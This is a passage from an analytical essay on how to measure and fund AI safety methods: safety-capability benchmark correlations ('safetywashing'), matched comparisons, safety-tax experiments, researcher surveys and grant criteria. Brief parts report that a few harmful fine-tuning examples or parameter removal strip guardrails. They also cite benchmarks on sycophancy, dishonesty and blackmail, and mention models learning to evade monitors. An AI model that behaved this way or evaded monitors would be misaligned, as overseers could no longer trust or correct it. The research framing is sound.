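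Trammell's model can represent this by adding a danger that safety work does not reduce. Suppose this danger multiplies the chance of survival by *e*^(−0.1), about 0.90, for each unit of capability. With *k* = 1 and a limit of 3 on capability, the chance of survival at *S* = 30 is 67% instead of 90%, and no amount of alignment research can raise it above 74%. The remaining risk depends only on how much capability developers build and on how well society protects itself against misuse.

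A reader of *ASI existential risk* replied that the alternatives to alignment, such as faster development of defensive technologies, are imperfect and can only provide more time. An aligned superintelligence, if anyone could build one, might protect the world far more reliably than human institutions do and so provide a lasting solution. In the example, the fixed danger of 0.1 per unit would shrink once the system was powerful enough to defend people against other uses of the technology. This requires whoever controls the first such system to use it for defence, and to do so before others use similar systems to cause harm. Lowering the alignment tax helps with neither, because it makes an aligned system easier to build for every developer, whatever their customers intend to do with it.

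## How to measure whether a method favours safety

Researchers need to measure a method's safety gain before they can estimate how much of it developers will cancel. A higher safety score is, on its own, weak evidence that a method favours safety, because general capability progress raises many safety scores too. A larger model, for example, makes fewer factual mistakes even if nobody has worked on its safety. Researchers therefore have to show that the method improved safety by more than the same amount of general capability progress would have.

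### Correlating safety with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) is the main attempt to separate progress on safety from progress in general capability. It measures how closely scores on popular safety benchmarks correlate with general capability across dozens of models. If the correlation is strong, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the better score as progress on safety.

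They used 26 openly available chat models, the smallest with half a billion parameters and the largest with 180 billion, and analysed 27 base models separately. Each model took 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. Ren and colleagues rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then combined them into one capabilities score per model:

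*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

Here *z* is the model's rescaled result on a benchmark and *w* is the weight of that benchmark. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most across the models. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, and averaged zero.

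Ren and colleagues then ranked the models twice, by capabilities score and by safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

In this formula, *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 for safety, two of them have ranks that differ by one, and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 80%.

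To help readers interpret the figures, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
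|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Drawing correct inferences from texts chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
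| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user seems to favour | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated highly with capabilities. Scores correlated about as strongly with training compute, at 83.1% for TruthfulQA. On some benchmarks the correlation with capabilities was negative, meaning that more capable models did worse, so Ren and colleagues reject the idea that capability progress makes AI safer overall. For example, progress that makes a model more truthful also gives it more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

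They also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would correlate with capability. ANLI and GCG both test whether a model holds up against inputs designed to make it fail, but only ANLI scores correlate closely with capability.

### What a high correlation implies

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability shows that scaling up models has already been raising the benchmark score, not that any particular safety method makes a model more capable. Researchers might find a way to improve one model's TruthfulQA score without changing its mathematics score, and TruthfulQA would still correlate with capability across models. A low correlation also does not show that a method leaves capabilities unchanged. Resistance to jailbreaks hardly improves with capability across models, but a training method that improves resistance could also make a model better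 at writing code.

The paper's example of this difference is the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from what turns out to be true. A lower score is better. The score is the sum of a calibration error, which is zero if the model is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence, and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and always gives 70% confidence. Its calibration error is 0 and its second term is 0.7 × 0.3, so its Brier score is 0.21. Another model answers 90% correctly but always gives 80% confidence. Its calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01 and its second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.10. The second model has the lower, and so better, score even though the first is better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%,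 while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%. But the Brier score may work well for comparing ways of calibrating a single model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities and try to design benchmarks with a low correlation. They want developers to claim better safety only when safety has improved relative to capabilities. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which summarises the paper, also advises safety researchers to leave problems highly correlated with capabilities to capabilities researchers and work on those that larger models will not solve.

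One commenter on that summary, shash42, objected that the correlations reflect how AI has progressed so far and are weak evidence about the benchmarks. More capable models usually came out later, when developers knew more about safety training, so safety scores could rise with capability because both rose over time. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received more safety work.

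The paper's results give this objection some support. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a −79.2% correlation with capability in base models, which have had no safety training, and a −31.4% correlation in chat models. The most likely reason for the difference is that safety training partly offset the tendency of more capable models to give more harmful answers, although chat and base models also differ in other ways.

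adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation does not show how much a score rises. If models rank in exactly the same order on capability and on a safety benchmark, but all score between 90.1 and 90.9 on the benchmark, nobody can advertise a larger model as a breakthrough in safety. A benchmark on which scores rise from 40 to 80 is much easier to misuse, even if a few models are out of order. adamk agreed that the spread of scores was a more natural way to make the point.

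A high correlation can also result from successful safety work. The ideal, according to adamk and colleagues, is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that more capable models are also safer. Supporters of a negative alignment tax hope for much the same thing. If RLHF had tied truthfulness to capability, scaling would now appear to solve truthfulness, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the alignment work had contributed nothing.

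### Newer models

Later studies support the warning about benchmarks, but the correlations they report are less consistent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. The overall findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

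BBQ, a test of bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

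Desai and colleagues also found that sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. Two benchmarks may therefore correlate because both use multiple-choice questions, even if one is supposed to measure safety and the other capability.

The choice of models and scoring rule can also change the answer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of agent behaviour from unsafe ones. Its headline score correlated with general knowledge at 0.76, but the share of safe records correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. Among the first nine models, that second correlation had been 0.85. The headline score is also easy to game, because a program that calls every record unsafe would score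 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

Research on honesty has given conflicting results. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty separately from accuracy, found that models trained with more compute tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −59.9% across 27 models. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested on factual accuracy and lowest on honesty, although the two scores had a slight positive correlation overall. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), by contrast, larger and newer models were generally less deceptive, with exceptions such as the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and general quality.

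Whether larger models do better on a safety measure can change even within a single family of models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, scoring 1.94 against 1.71 on a scale where lower is better. In the next generation, the larger models were slightly less sycophantic, at 1.46 against 1.53. In 2024, adamk and colleagues had predicted that sycophancy might come to improve with scale, as truthfulness had. One comparison at one company is not enough to confirm this, and the paper could not establish whether a change in Google's training was responsible.

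*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a model family that improved on one measure and worsened on another as it grew. When Qwen2.5-VL, which handles both images and text, went from 7 to 72 billion parameters, its rate of answering from the text without using the image fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, but its rate of going along with a user's false claim about an image rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. The paper adds that most studies of this kind use only two to five model sizes, or mix unrelated families, and define safety differently.

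Developers' choices also affect safety in ways that capability does not explain. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found large differences between companies in how well their models resisted jailbreaks and avoided blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages and found that higher scores on a knowledge test were associated with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 once the analysis subtracted each model's and each language's average. Model rankings therefore cannot replace an experiment on the method itself.

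### Testing a single method

Researchers can test a method directly by applying it to a fixed model and measuring safety and capability before and after. They then need a comparison model that reached the same capability without the method. The method's net safety gain is

safety with the method − safety of an equally capable model made without it.

These invented numbers show how the comparison works:

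| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 60 |
| Starting model plus the method | 54 | 70 |
| Equally capable model made without the method | 54 | 66 |

The method adds 10 points of safety and 4 of capability. Raising capability by 4 points would by itself have added 6 points of safety, so the net gain is 4. Someone who compared only the first two rows would credit the method with all 10 points and a negative alignment tax. Another method might add 5 points of safety and none of capability, so its comparison model is the starting model and its net gain is 5. It looks half as good as the first method in a before-and-after test, but it favours safety more.

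For a property that gets worse as models improve, the adjustment increases the method's net gain. If gaining 4 points of capability without the method would have lowered safety from 60 to 54, the comparison model would score 54, and a method that raised safety to 70 would have a net gain of 16 points. Leaving out this adjustment would undervalue work on sycophancy or weapons knowledge.

Getting a comparison model is the hardest part. The cleanest option is to train the same starting model on ordinary data, such as coding and mathematics problems, until its capability score reaches 54. Using other models from the same family takes less compute. If the next size up scores 58 for capability and 72 for safety, a straight line between the two models' scores gives a safety score of 66 at a capability of 54. But the developer may have given the larger model more safety training, which would bring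 back the problem that shash42 identified.

Two models might have the same average capability score even though one is much better at breaking into computer systems. Researchers should therefore also match models on the most dangerous capabilities, or at least report their scores on them.

Weak models can also look safe because they lack the skill to carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined, gives an agent harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models by this measure, but it had the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science and recognised only 4% of safe records as safe on R-Judge. Some of its apparent safety may be incompetence, which a comparison with an equally capable model would help to reveal.

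Detecting small differences takes many test runs. If each safety score in the table has a standard error of 2 points, the net gain of 4 has a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, so the method might have no advantage. The simple gain of 10 would look reliable with the same errors.

Ren and colleagues are sceptical of relying on researchers to hold the model constant. Early work on image recognition used robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted back to measures that did not. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark, as with calibration error. That makes safetywashing harder, but researchers still have to test a model's other abilities to find out how a method affects them.

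### Before-and-after experiments

Most published experiments on the safety tax do the first half of this test. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change in reasoning as

reasoning after safety training − reasoning before it,

and counts a tax only when the result is negative. A method that improves reasoning therefore has a tax of zero, whether the improvement is 1 point or 20. Like the filter that Chen and colleagues used, this definition misses capabilities externalities.

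*Safety Tax* (2025) measured a large loss of reasoning accuracy when reasoning models that had become less safe during reasoning training were fine-tuned on safety data. Examples that taught the models to refuse directly reduced accuracy by 15.16 points in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and by 14.64 points in another model, LIMO. A gentler set of examples, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

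The size of such a loss depends on how the safety training is done. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote the safety examples to resemble text the model would have produced itself. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on the direct-refusal data and 21.2% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on another dataset, and the models stayed as safe. Models lost more reasoning ability when the training examples were further from their usual output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* also reports success from merging models, although a slight loss remained.

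These results show that engineers can lower a performance tax without adding new abilities. They compare the new model with the original model or with the same model after cruder safety training, so an improvement means they have recovered lost ability. Whether that counts as a capabilities externality depends on what the developer would have released otherwise. If the developer would have skipped the safety training, the better method gives the public a safer model with little loss of ability. If the developer would have used the cruder training and accepted the loss, the better method also gives the public a more capable model.

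Fair comparisons between safety methods also need matched resources. *ThinkSafe* (2026) initially compared its method, which has a model generate its own safety training examples, with others that had used different amounts of data, so the extra data might have explained any difference in results. When one of the other methods, SafePath, was given the same set of prompts, it still produced harmful answers 11.50% of the time, against 4.50% for ThinkSafe.

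A good test would repeat the measurement on models of several sizes, since Bai and colleagues found that RLHF's performance tax depended on size. It would also check for over-refusal, because Desai and colleagues found that models that refused harmful requests more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too.

Evaluators should then try to undo the safety gain. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In another, removing about 3% of a model's parameters made it unsafe with little effect on its usefulness. If a method's safety gain is this easy to remove and its capability gain remains, the net gain of 4 points in the example could become a net loss once someone modifies the model.

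### What no benchmark captures

Even a perfect matched test measures a method's effect on one model, not how many developers will adopt it. Suppose one developer in five adopts a method with a net safety gain of 8 points, while four in five adopt a simpler one with a gain of 3. Averaged over all five developers, the first method adds 1.6 points and the second adds 2.4. Measuring the development tax and running cost alongside the safety gain would help predict adoption, but would not show what each company is willing to accept.

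Investment is missing too, since a filter that adds no capability can still make a product safe enough to sell.

The test does not measure timing either. As with RLHF, the safety gain and the capability gain each matter only until they would have arrived anyway. To convert points into months, researchers would need to know how quickly the rest of the field was gaining points. If leading models were gaining 16 capability points a year by other means, the 4 points in the example would move a developer forward by three months if it could add them to its best model. The whole field would move forward by less than that if other developers could not copy the method, or if those 4 points overlapped with gains already on the way.

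Companies could record some of the missing information, such as how many days a safeguard with a lower alignment tax removed from a release schedule and which competitors adopted it within a year. Without such records, estimates of a method's effect on timing can differ as widely as Christiano's and Habryka's did for ChatGPT.

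## How researchers and funders decide what to support

Researchers have to choose projects, and funders applicants, before anyone can measure the work's effects. So they rely on general rules and on their sense of what their colleagues think.

### What alignment researchers say

In spring 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people active in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The researchers rated statements about their field on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then predicted how the alignment community as a whole would rate them.

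*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 70% of the researchers surveyed disagreed, somewhat or strongly, that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work than the survey found.

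AE Studio suggests that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work would hardly add to the speed, which is close to Christiano's argument. The survey had no question about their reasons, though. More than 60% of the researchers also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so at least 30% must have both supported a slowdown and rejected a ban on alignment research that might advance capabilities (70% + 60% − 100%). These views are consistent, because a person can want governments to slow a whole industry and still think that one research project makes little difference to its pace.

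The statements were worded too strongly to reveal much more. Almost any alignment project has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. A researcher who would accept a 1% chance of a small advance but refuse a 20% chance would disagree with the statement, and so would a researcher who never thinks about side effects. So we can infer from the 70% that few respondents want an absolute ban, but not how large a side effect they would accept. Similarly, someone who believes that alignment and capabilities conflict nine times out of ten could disagree that they are "mutually exclusive".

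Two respondents told AE Studio that these questions were unclear. Cameron Berg, one of the survey's authors, has defended the effective altruism survey against a differently worded one, pointing out that answers in psychological research are sensitive to phrasing. A more informative question would describe a project's expected safety gain and ask how many weeks of capabilities acceleration the respondent would accept in return.

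The survey's sample may also have been unrepresentative. One reader had abandoned the survey because it was long and, as he remembered it, poorly phrased in places. He expected the respondents to be mostly junior people with time to spare, and thought a little-known company would put others off. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers were receiving funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and they came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and about twenty other organisations. This shows that AE Studio reached working researchers, but the list of organisations does not show how typical the sample was, because one respondent was enough for an organisation to be included.

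The sample also affects the finding that researchers misjudge their colleagues. AE Studio asked respondents to predict the views of the whole community, then compared the predictions with the respondents' own views. Suppose that 54% of all alignment researchers reject the ban, and that people who reject it are twice as likely to fill in the survey. The survey would then find that 70% reject it (1.08 ÷ 1.54), and a respondent who had correctly predicted 54% would seem wrong. If the misjudgement is real, researchers who overestimate their colleagues' disapproval may avoid proposing work that most of the field would accept.

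### Choosing problems without capabilities externalities

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors advised safety researchers to avoid advancing capabilities as a side effect of their work (capabilities externalities). They listed open problems that researchers could study experimentally while avoiding this side effect. These included making AI systems honest, robust against inputs designed to fool them, averse to seeking power and able to make moral decisions. Hendrycks and his co-authors considered the last two extremely neglected.

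One reason for the rule is that safety researchers are scarce. If capabilities researchers will solve a problem anyway, a safety researcher can do more good elsewhere. The rule also limits self-deception, since someone who enjoys capabilities work can nearly always think of a way it might help safety. And a researcher can partly check whether a method follows the rule by running ordinary benchmarks before and after applying it, without forecasting what the whole industry will do.

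Its main weakness is that those benchmarks cover only effects through performance and miss those through investment, tools and earlier release. It is also hard to tell in advance which problems are free of side effects. Moral decision-making was on the 2022 list, but the *Safetywashing* study, which Hendrycks co-wrote, later found that scores on a test of everyday moral norms correlated closely with general capability.

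The rule can also be too strict. If researchers rejected every method that made a model more capable, they would have rejected RLHF and would have to reject any successor with a negative alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that such a taboo could backfire, because the pressure to build more capable AI would continue anyway. A looser rule would accept a capability gain if the method improved safety more than an equal gain in capability normally would. This would allow more useful work, but it requires a matched comparison that few published experiments make.

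### Preferring slow conceptual work

Soares concluded that people should favour theoretical work because it includes steps that extra researchers cannot speed up. But AE Studio found that alignment researchers were least excited about theory. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), followed by practical methods such as fine-tuning and removing deception, and then by plans to have AI systems solve alignment. The respondents predicted this order accurately, so they knew their colleagues' research preferences better than their attitudes to capabilities.

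Researchers generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI or covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio suspects that people prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige in the short term. AE Studio has an interest in this explanation because it works on neglected approaches that it would itself class as theory.

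Funding may push in the same direction. In the discussion of the survey, a representative of MATS, which trains alignment researchers, said that funders seemed to have a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms. After three years, a failed theory may look the same as a slow but successful one, whereas an evaluation project should have produced a working test. Funders who want to follow Soares's advice would therefore have to rely on their judgement of the researchers and their reasoning for much longer before expecting results.

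### Asking who will use the work

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that no field of technical research is safe regardless of who uses it. An AI system that reliably does what its user intends can help that user write the code for an unsafe AI system, and a truthful one can answer the user's questions about how to build it. Interpretability can speed up development by helping developers understand what they are building.

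Critch also objects to putting research on a single scale, with safety at one end and capabilities at the other. He makes three separate claims:

- Alignment advances almost always bring AGI closer, because companies quickly use them to ship products and to build better tools for their own developers.
- Some safety advances make humanity less safe.
- Bringing AGI closer sometimes makes humanity safer, for example by leaving less of an overhang of unused computing power.

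He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because it helped the public come to terms with what AI could do. He adds that he may be wrong about this and that his argument doesn't depend on it.

He advises working out who will receive an idea and what they will do with it. He also warns that large alliances tend to blur terms such as "safety", "alignment" and "security" because vague terms attract more members. For example, two people can support "AI safety" when one wants products that follow instructions and the other wants to prevent extinction.

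One way to apply this advice is to estimate a project's effect on each danger separately. Take scalable oversight, which means methods that help people judge AI work too difficult for them to judge unaided. More accurate feedback makes an AI system less likely to learn the wrong aims. It also makes the system easier to sell, which may bring misuse and arms races closer. These invented figures show how much the total can differ from the intended effect:

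| Danger | Risk without the project | Risk with the project |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues the wrong aims | 10% | 8% |
| People misuse AI | 3% | 4% |
| Companies or countries race | 5% | 5.5% |
| Sum | 18% | 17.5% |

The project is still worthwhile, but its benefit is half a percentage point instead of two. If the misuse risk rose to 5%, the project would do harm.

Critch's approach accounts for effects that the externality rule misses, including investment and misuse. It also gives different answers for the same method depending on who uses it, which seems right. However, it depends on social forecasts that technical researchers have little training in. Two careful people could reach opposite conclusions about a method, with no test result to settle the matter. This makes the approach easier to bias towards a preferred conclusion than a benchmark comparison.

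### Keeping results back

Researchers can also do the work but limit who learns about it, so that companies can't use it to move faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, has long kept some of its ideas secret.

Secrecy slows safety research too, because alignment researchers make faster progress when they can build on and criticise each other's work. Even publishing most ideas may not be enough. Suppose the field publishes 80% of its useful ideas and a follow-up project needs five of them. If researchers withhold ideas at random, an outsider has all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so withholding a fifth of the ideas blocks about two-thirds of such projects. For reasons like this, some alignment researchers think the institute has been too cautious.

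A narrower policy is to delay publishing ideas that may be important and that the researcher expects anyone building AGI would have to discover. The researcher keeps such an idea private until someone else publishes it, then openly discusses the safety work that depends on it. This avoids speeding up the discovery and still lets other researchers use the safety work later. However, nobody else can check the idea in the meantime, so the researcher may spend years building on a mistake. The safety work also starts to spread only when capabilities researchers already have the idea, which may leave little time to use it.

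Delaying publication conflicts with the aim of lowering the alignment tax, because a method lowers the tax for other developers only if they can get it. A researcher could share it privately with a few companies, but would then have to decide which companies deserve it, and the least careful developers would still face the old tax or skip the safeguard. Publication makes more sense for a method that only reduces overhead than for one that is commercially valuable mainly because it improves the model.

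Some critics think researchers worry too much about speeding up AI. They argue that people fear causing harm more than they value preventing it, and treat uncertain harms as more likely than equally uncertain benefits. They add that if worried people avoid AI companies, those companies will still exist but with fewer staff who care about the danger. The usual reply is that some work speeds up AI a great deal for almost no safety benefit, and that researchers cannot recognise it if they decide in advance to ignore acceleration. This favours deciding case by case over a general policy of secrecy or openness. Such decisions are slow and stressful, and the people who make them may never learn whether they were right.

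### What funders ask for

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation, offered $20 million over two years in partnership with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It excluded projects whose safety gains would come "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. For example, a project that made a medical AI system safer only by making its diagnoses more accurate would not have qualified.

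Because of the word "primarily", the condition rules out capabilities work that applicants present as safety work, but not a safety method that also improves performance. Applicants had to describe the system's components, explain the kind of safety they were aiming for, state the conditions under which it would hold, and plan how to validate it. They did not have to estimate the project's effect on capabilities. NSF's reviewers also judged each project's benefits to society, and the agency lists US economic competitiveness as an example. A reviewer could therefore have counted a small performance gain in the project's favour.

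ExecutiveGov reports that NSF selected 11 projects to receive $10.9 million. Some of them built on distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the range of possible outcomes instead of only the average. This helps the system account for rare disasters, but it may also make it better at its task. In announcing the awards, NSF's director said the agency funds AI research both to find opportunities for innovation and to improve safety. An agency with both aims has less reason than a safety charity to avoid funding safety work that also advances capabilities.

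Two years later, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) issued its own call, *Request for Proposals* (2025). The funder planned to spend about $40 million within five months on 21 areas of technical safety research, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. It said it wanted to control AI agents that are close to human ability and to find techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems. The call set no limit on capability side effects and did not ask applicants to estimate them.

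Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) includes a research area on cases in which a model breaks its developer's rules. Applicants had to study cases where the model competently pursues a goal it should not have, not ordinary mistakes, which Open Philanthropy expects to become rarer as models become more capable. This criterion leaves capabilities researchers the problems they are likely to solve anyway, although Open Philanthropy chose it to find lasting safety problems, not to avoid accelerating capabilities.

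Open Philanthropy did not make a low alignment tax a general condition of funding. It invited proposals for new kinds of language model that would be easier to understand, and said they need not compete with mainstream models. A design with a high alignment tax could therefore qualify, although the funder warned that its bar for this topic would be high. It also set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new ways to align superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Soares's advice. It set no such bar for theoretical work on how models generalise from their training.

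More recent documents give less detail. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a placement in which trainees help the funder's technical safety team assess possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Trainees may also draft part of a future call for proposals. The team can use neglectedness to mark down research that AI companies would fund anyway. None of the three criteria directly covers capability side effects, though a grantmaker could count them as reducing a project's importance.

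Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered grants from under $1 million to more than $5 million for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI. Its stated purpose was to make trustworthy deployment possible. A method that lets a company release a system safely, and therefore sooner, serves that purpose, but people worried about acceleration would count the earlier release as a disadvantage.

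### One proposal under different rules

Suppose a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests adds 4% to the cost of running a model. A team proposes to fine-tune the model so that a probe can detect harmful requests from the model's internal computations. The probe would also catch 95%, but add only 2% to the cost. In early tests, the fine-tuning also raised the model's average score on general benchmarks from 70 to 71.

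With the five developers whose ceilings are 0, 2, 5, 15 and 30%, the cut would increase the number using the filter from three to four. If ordinary research raises leading models' scores by 10 points a year, the extra point is worth at most about five weeks to a single developer. The rules and calls for proposals would treat the project as follows:

| Rule or funder | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
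| No capabilities externalities at all | Reject | The general score rises |
| Safety must improve more than capability alone would improve it | Probably reject | The filter catches no more than before |
| Prefer slow conceptual work | Low priority | The project is engineering |
| Ask who will use it | Open | The answer depends on the adopters and on what they block |
| Withhold or delay publication | Accept, with limits | The team could publish the probe but not the fine-tuning |
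| NSF, filter against deliberate attacks | Reject | The call excluded defence against adversaries |
| NSF, filter against accidental harm | Open | The safety benefit does not come from better performance |
| Open Philanthropy, making a single model robust | Reject | The call excluded filters around a model |
| Open Philanthropy, monitoring with probes | Eligible | The call invited tests of how useful probes are |
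| Schmidt Sciences | Open | The project serves the stated aim, but the performance gain could count either way |

Surprisingly, the method adds capability and no safety under the looser externality rule, because on any one model the filter catches the same 95%. Its whole benefit comes from the fourth developer, which previously had no filter, and a matched test does not count new adopters. The team could satisfy even the strict rule if it could keep the lower cost without the extra point, for example by fine-tuning on data that teaches the model nothing else.

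Under Critch's approach, the reviewer would have to know who the fourth developer is. The cut is valuable if that developer runs a popular chatbot that people could otherwise use to plan attacks, but achieves little if the developer has few users and no dangerous capabilities. A government could also train the same inexpensive filter to block political criticism, since a probe can learn to recognise whatever the government chooses.

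Neither funder's rejection had anything to do with the extra benchmark point. NSF excluded all work on securing systems against adversaries. Open Philanthropy wanted one research area to produce models that never try to break the rules, because it considers it risky to rely heavily on monitors that people or the models themselves may learn to evade. It hoped to support some monitoring work in another area, so a team ineligible in the first could be eligible in the second.

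NSF's rule on performance would have mattered only if the team had claimed that the higher benchmark score was itself the safety gain. Open Philanthropy did not ask about the score in its main call. Either funder could have asked applicants to report general benchmark results before and after applying their method, which would add little work to a project that already has to test the model. Reviewers would still have to judge how much acceleration to accept in exchange for a fourth adopter.
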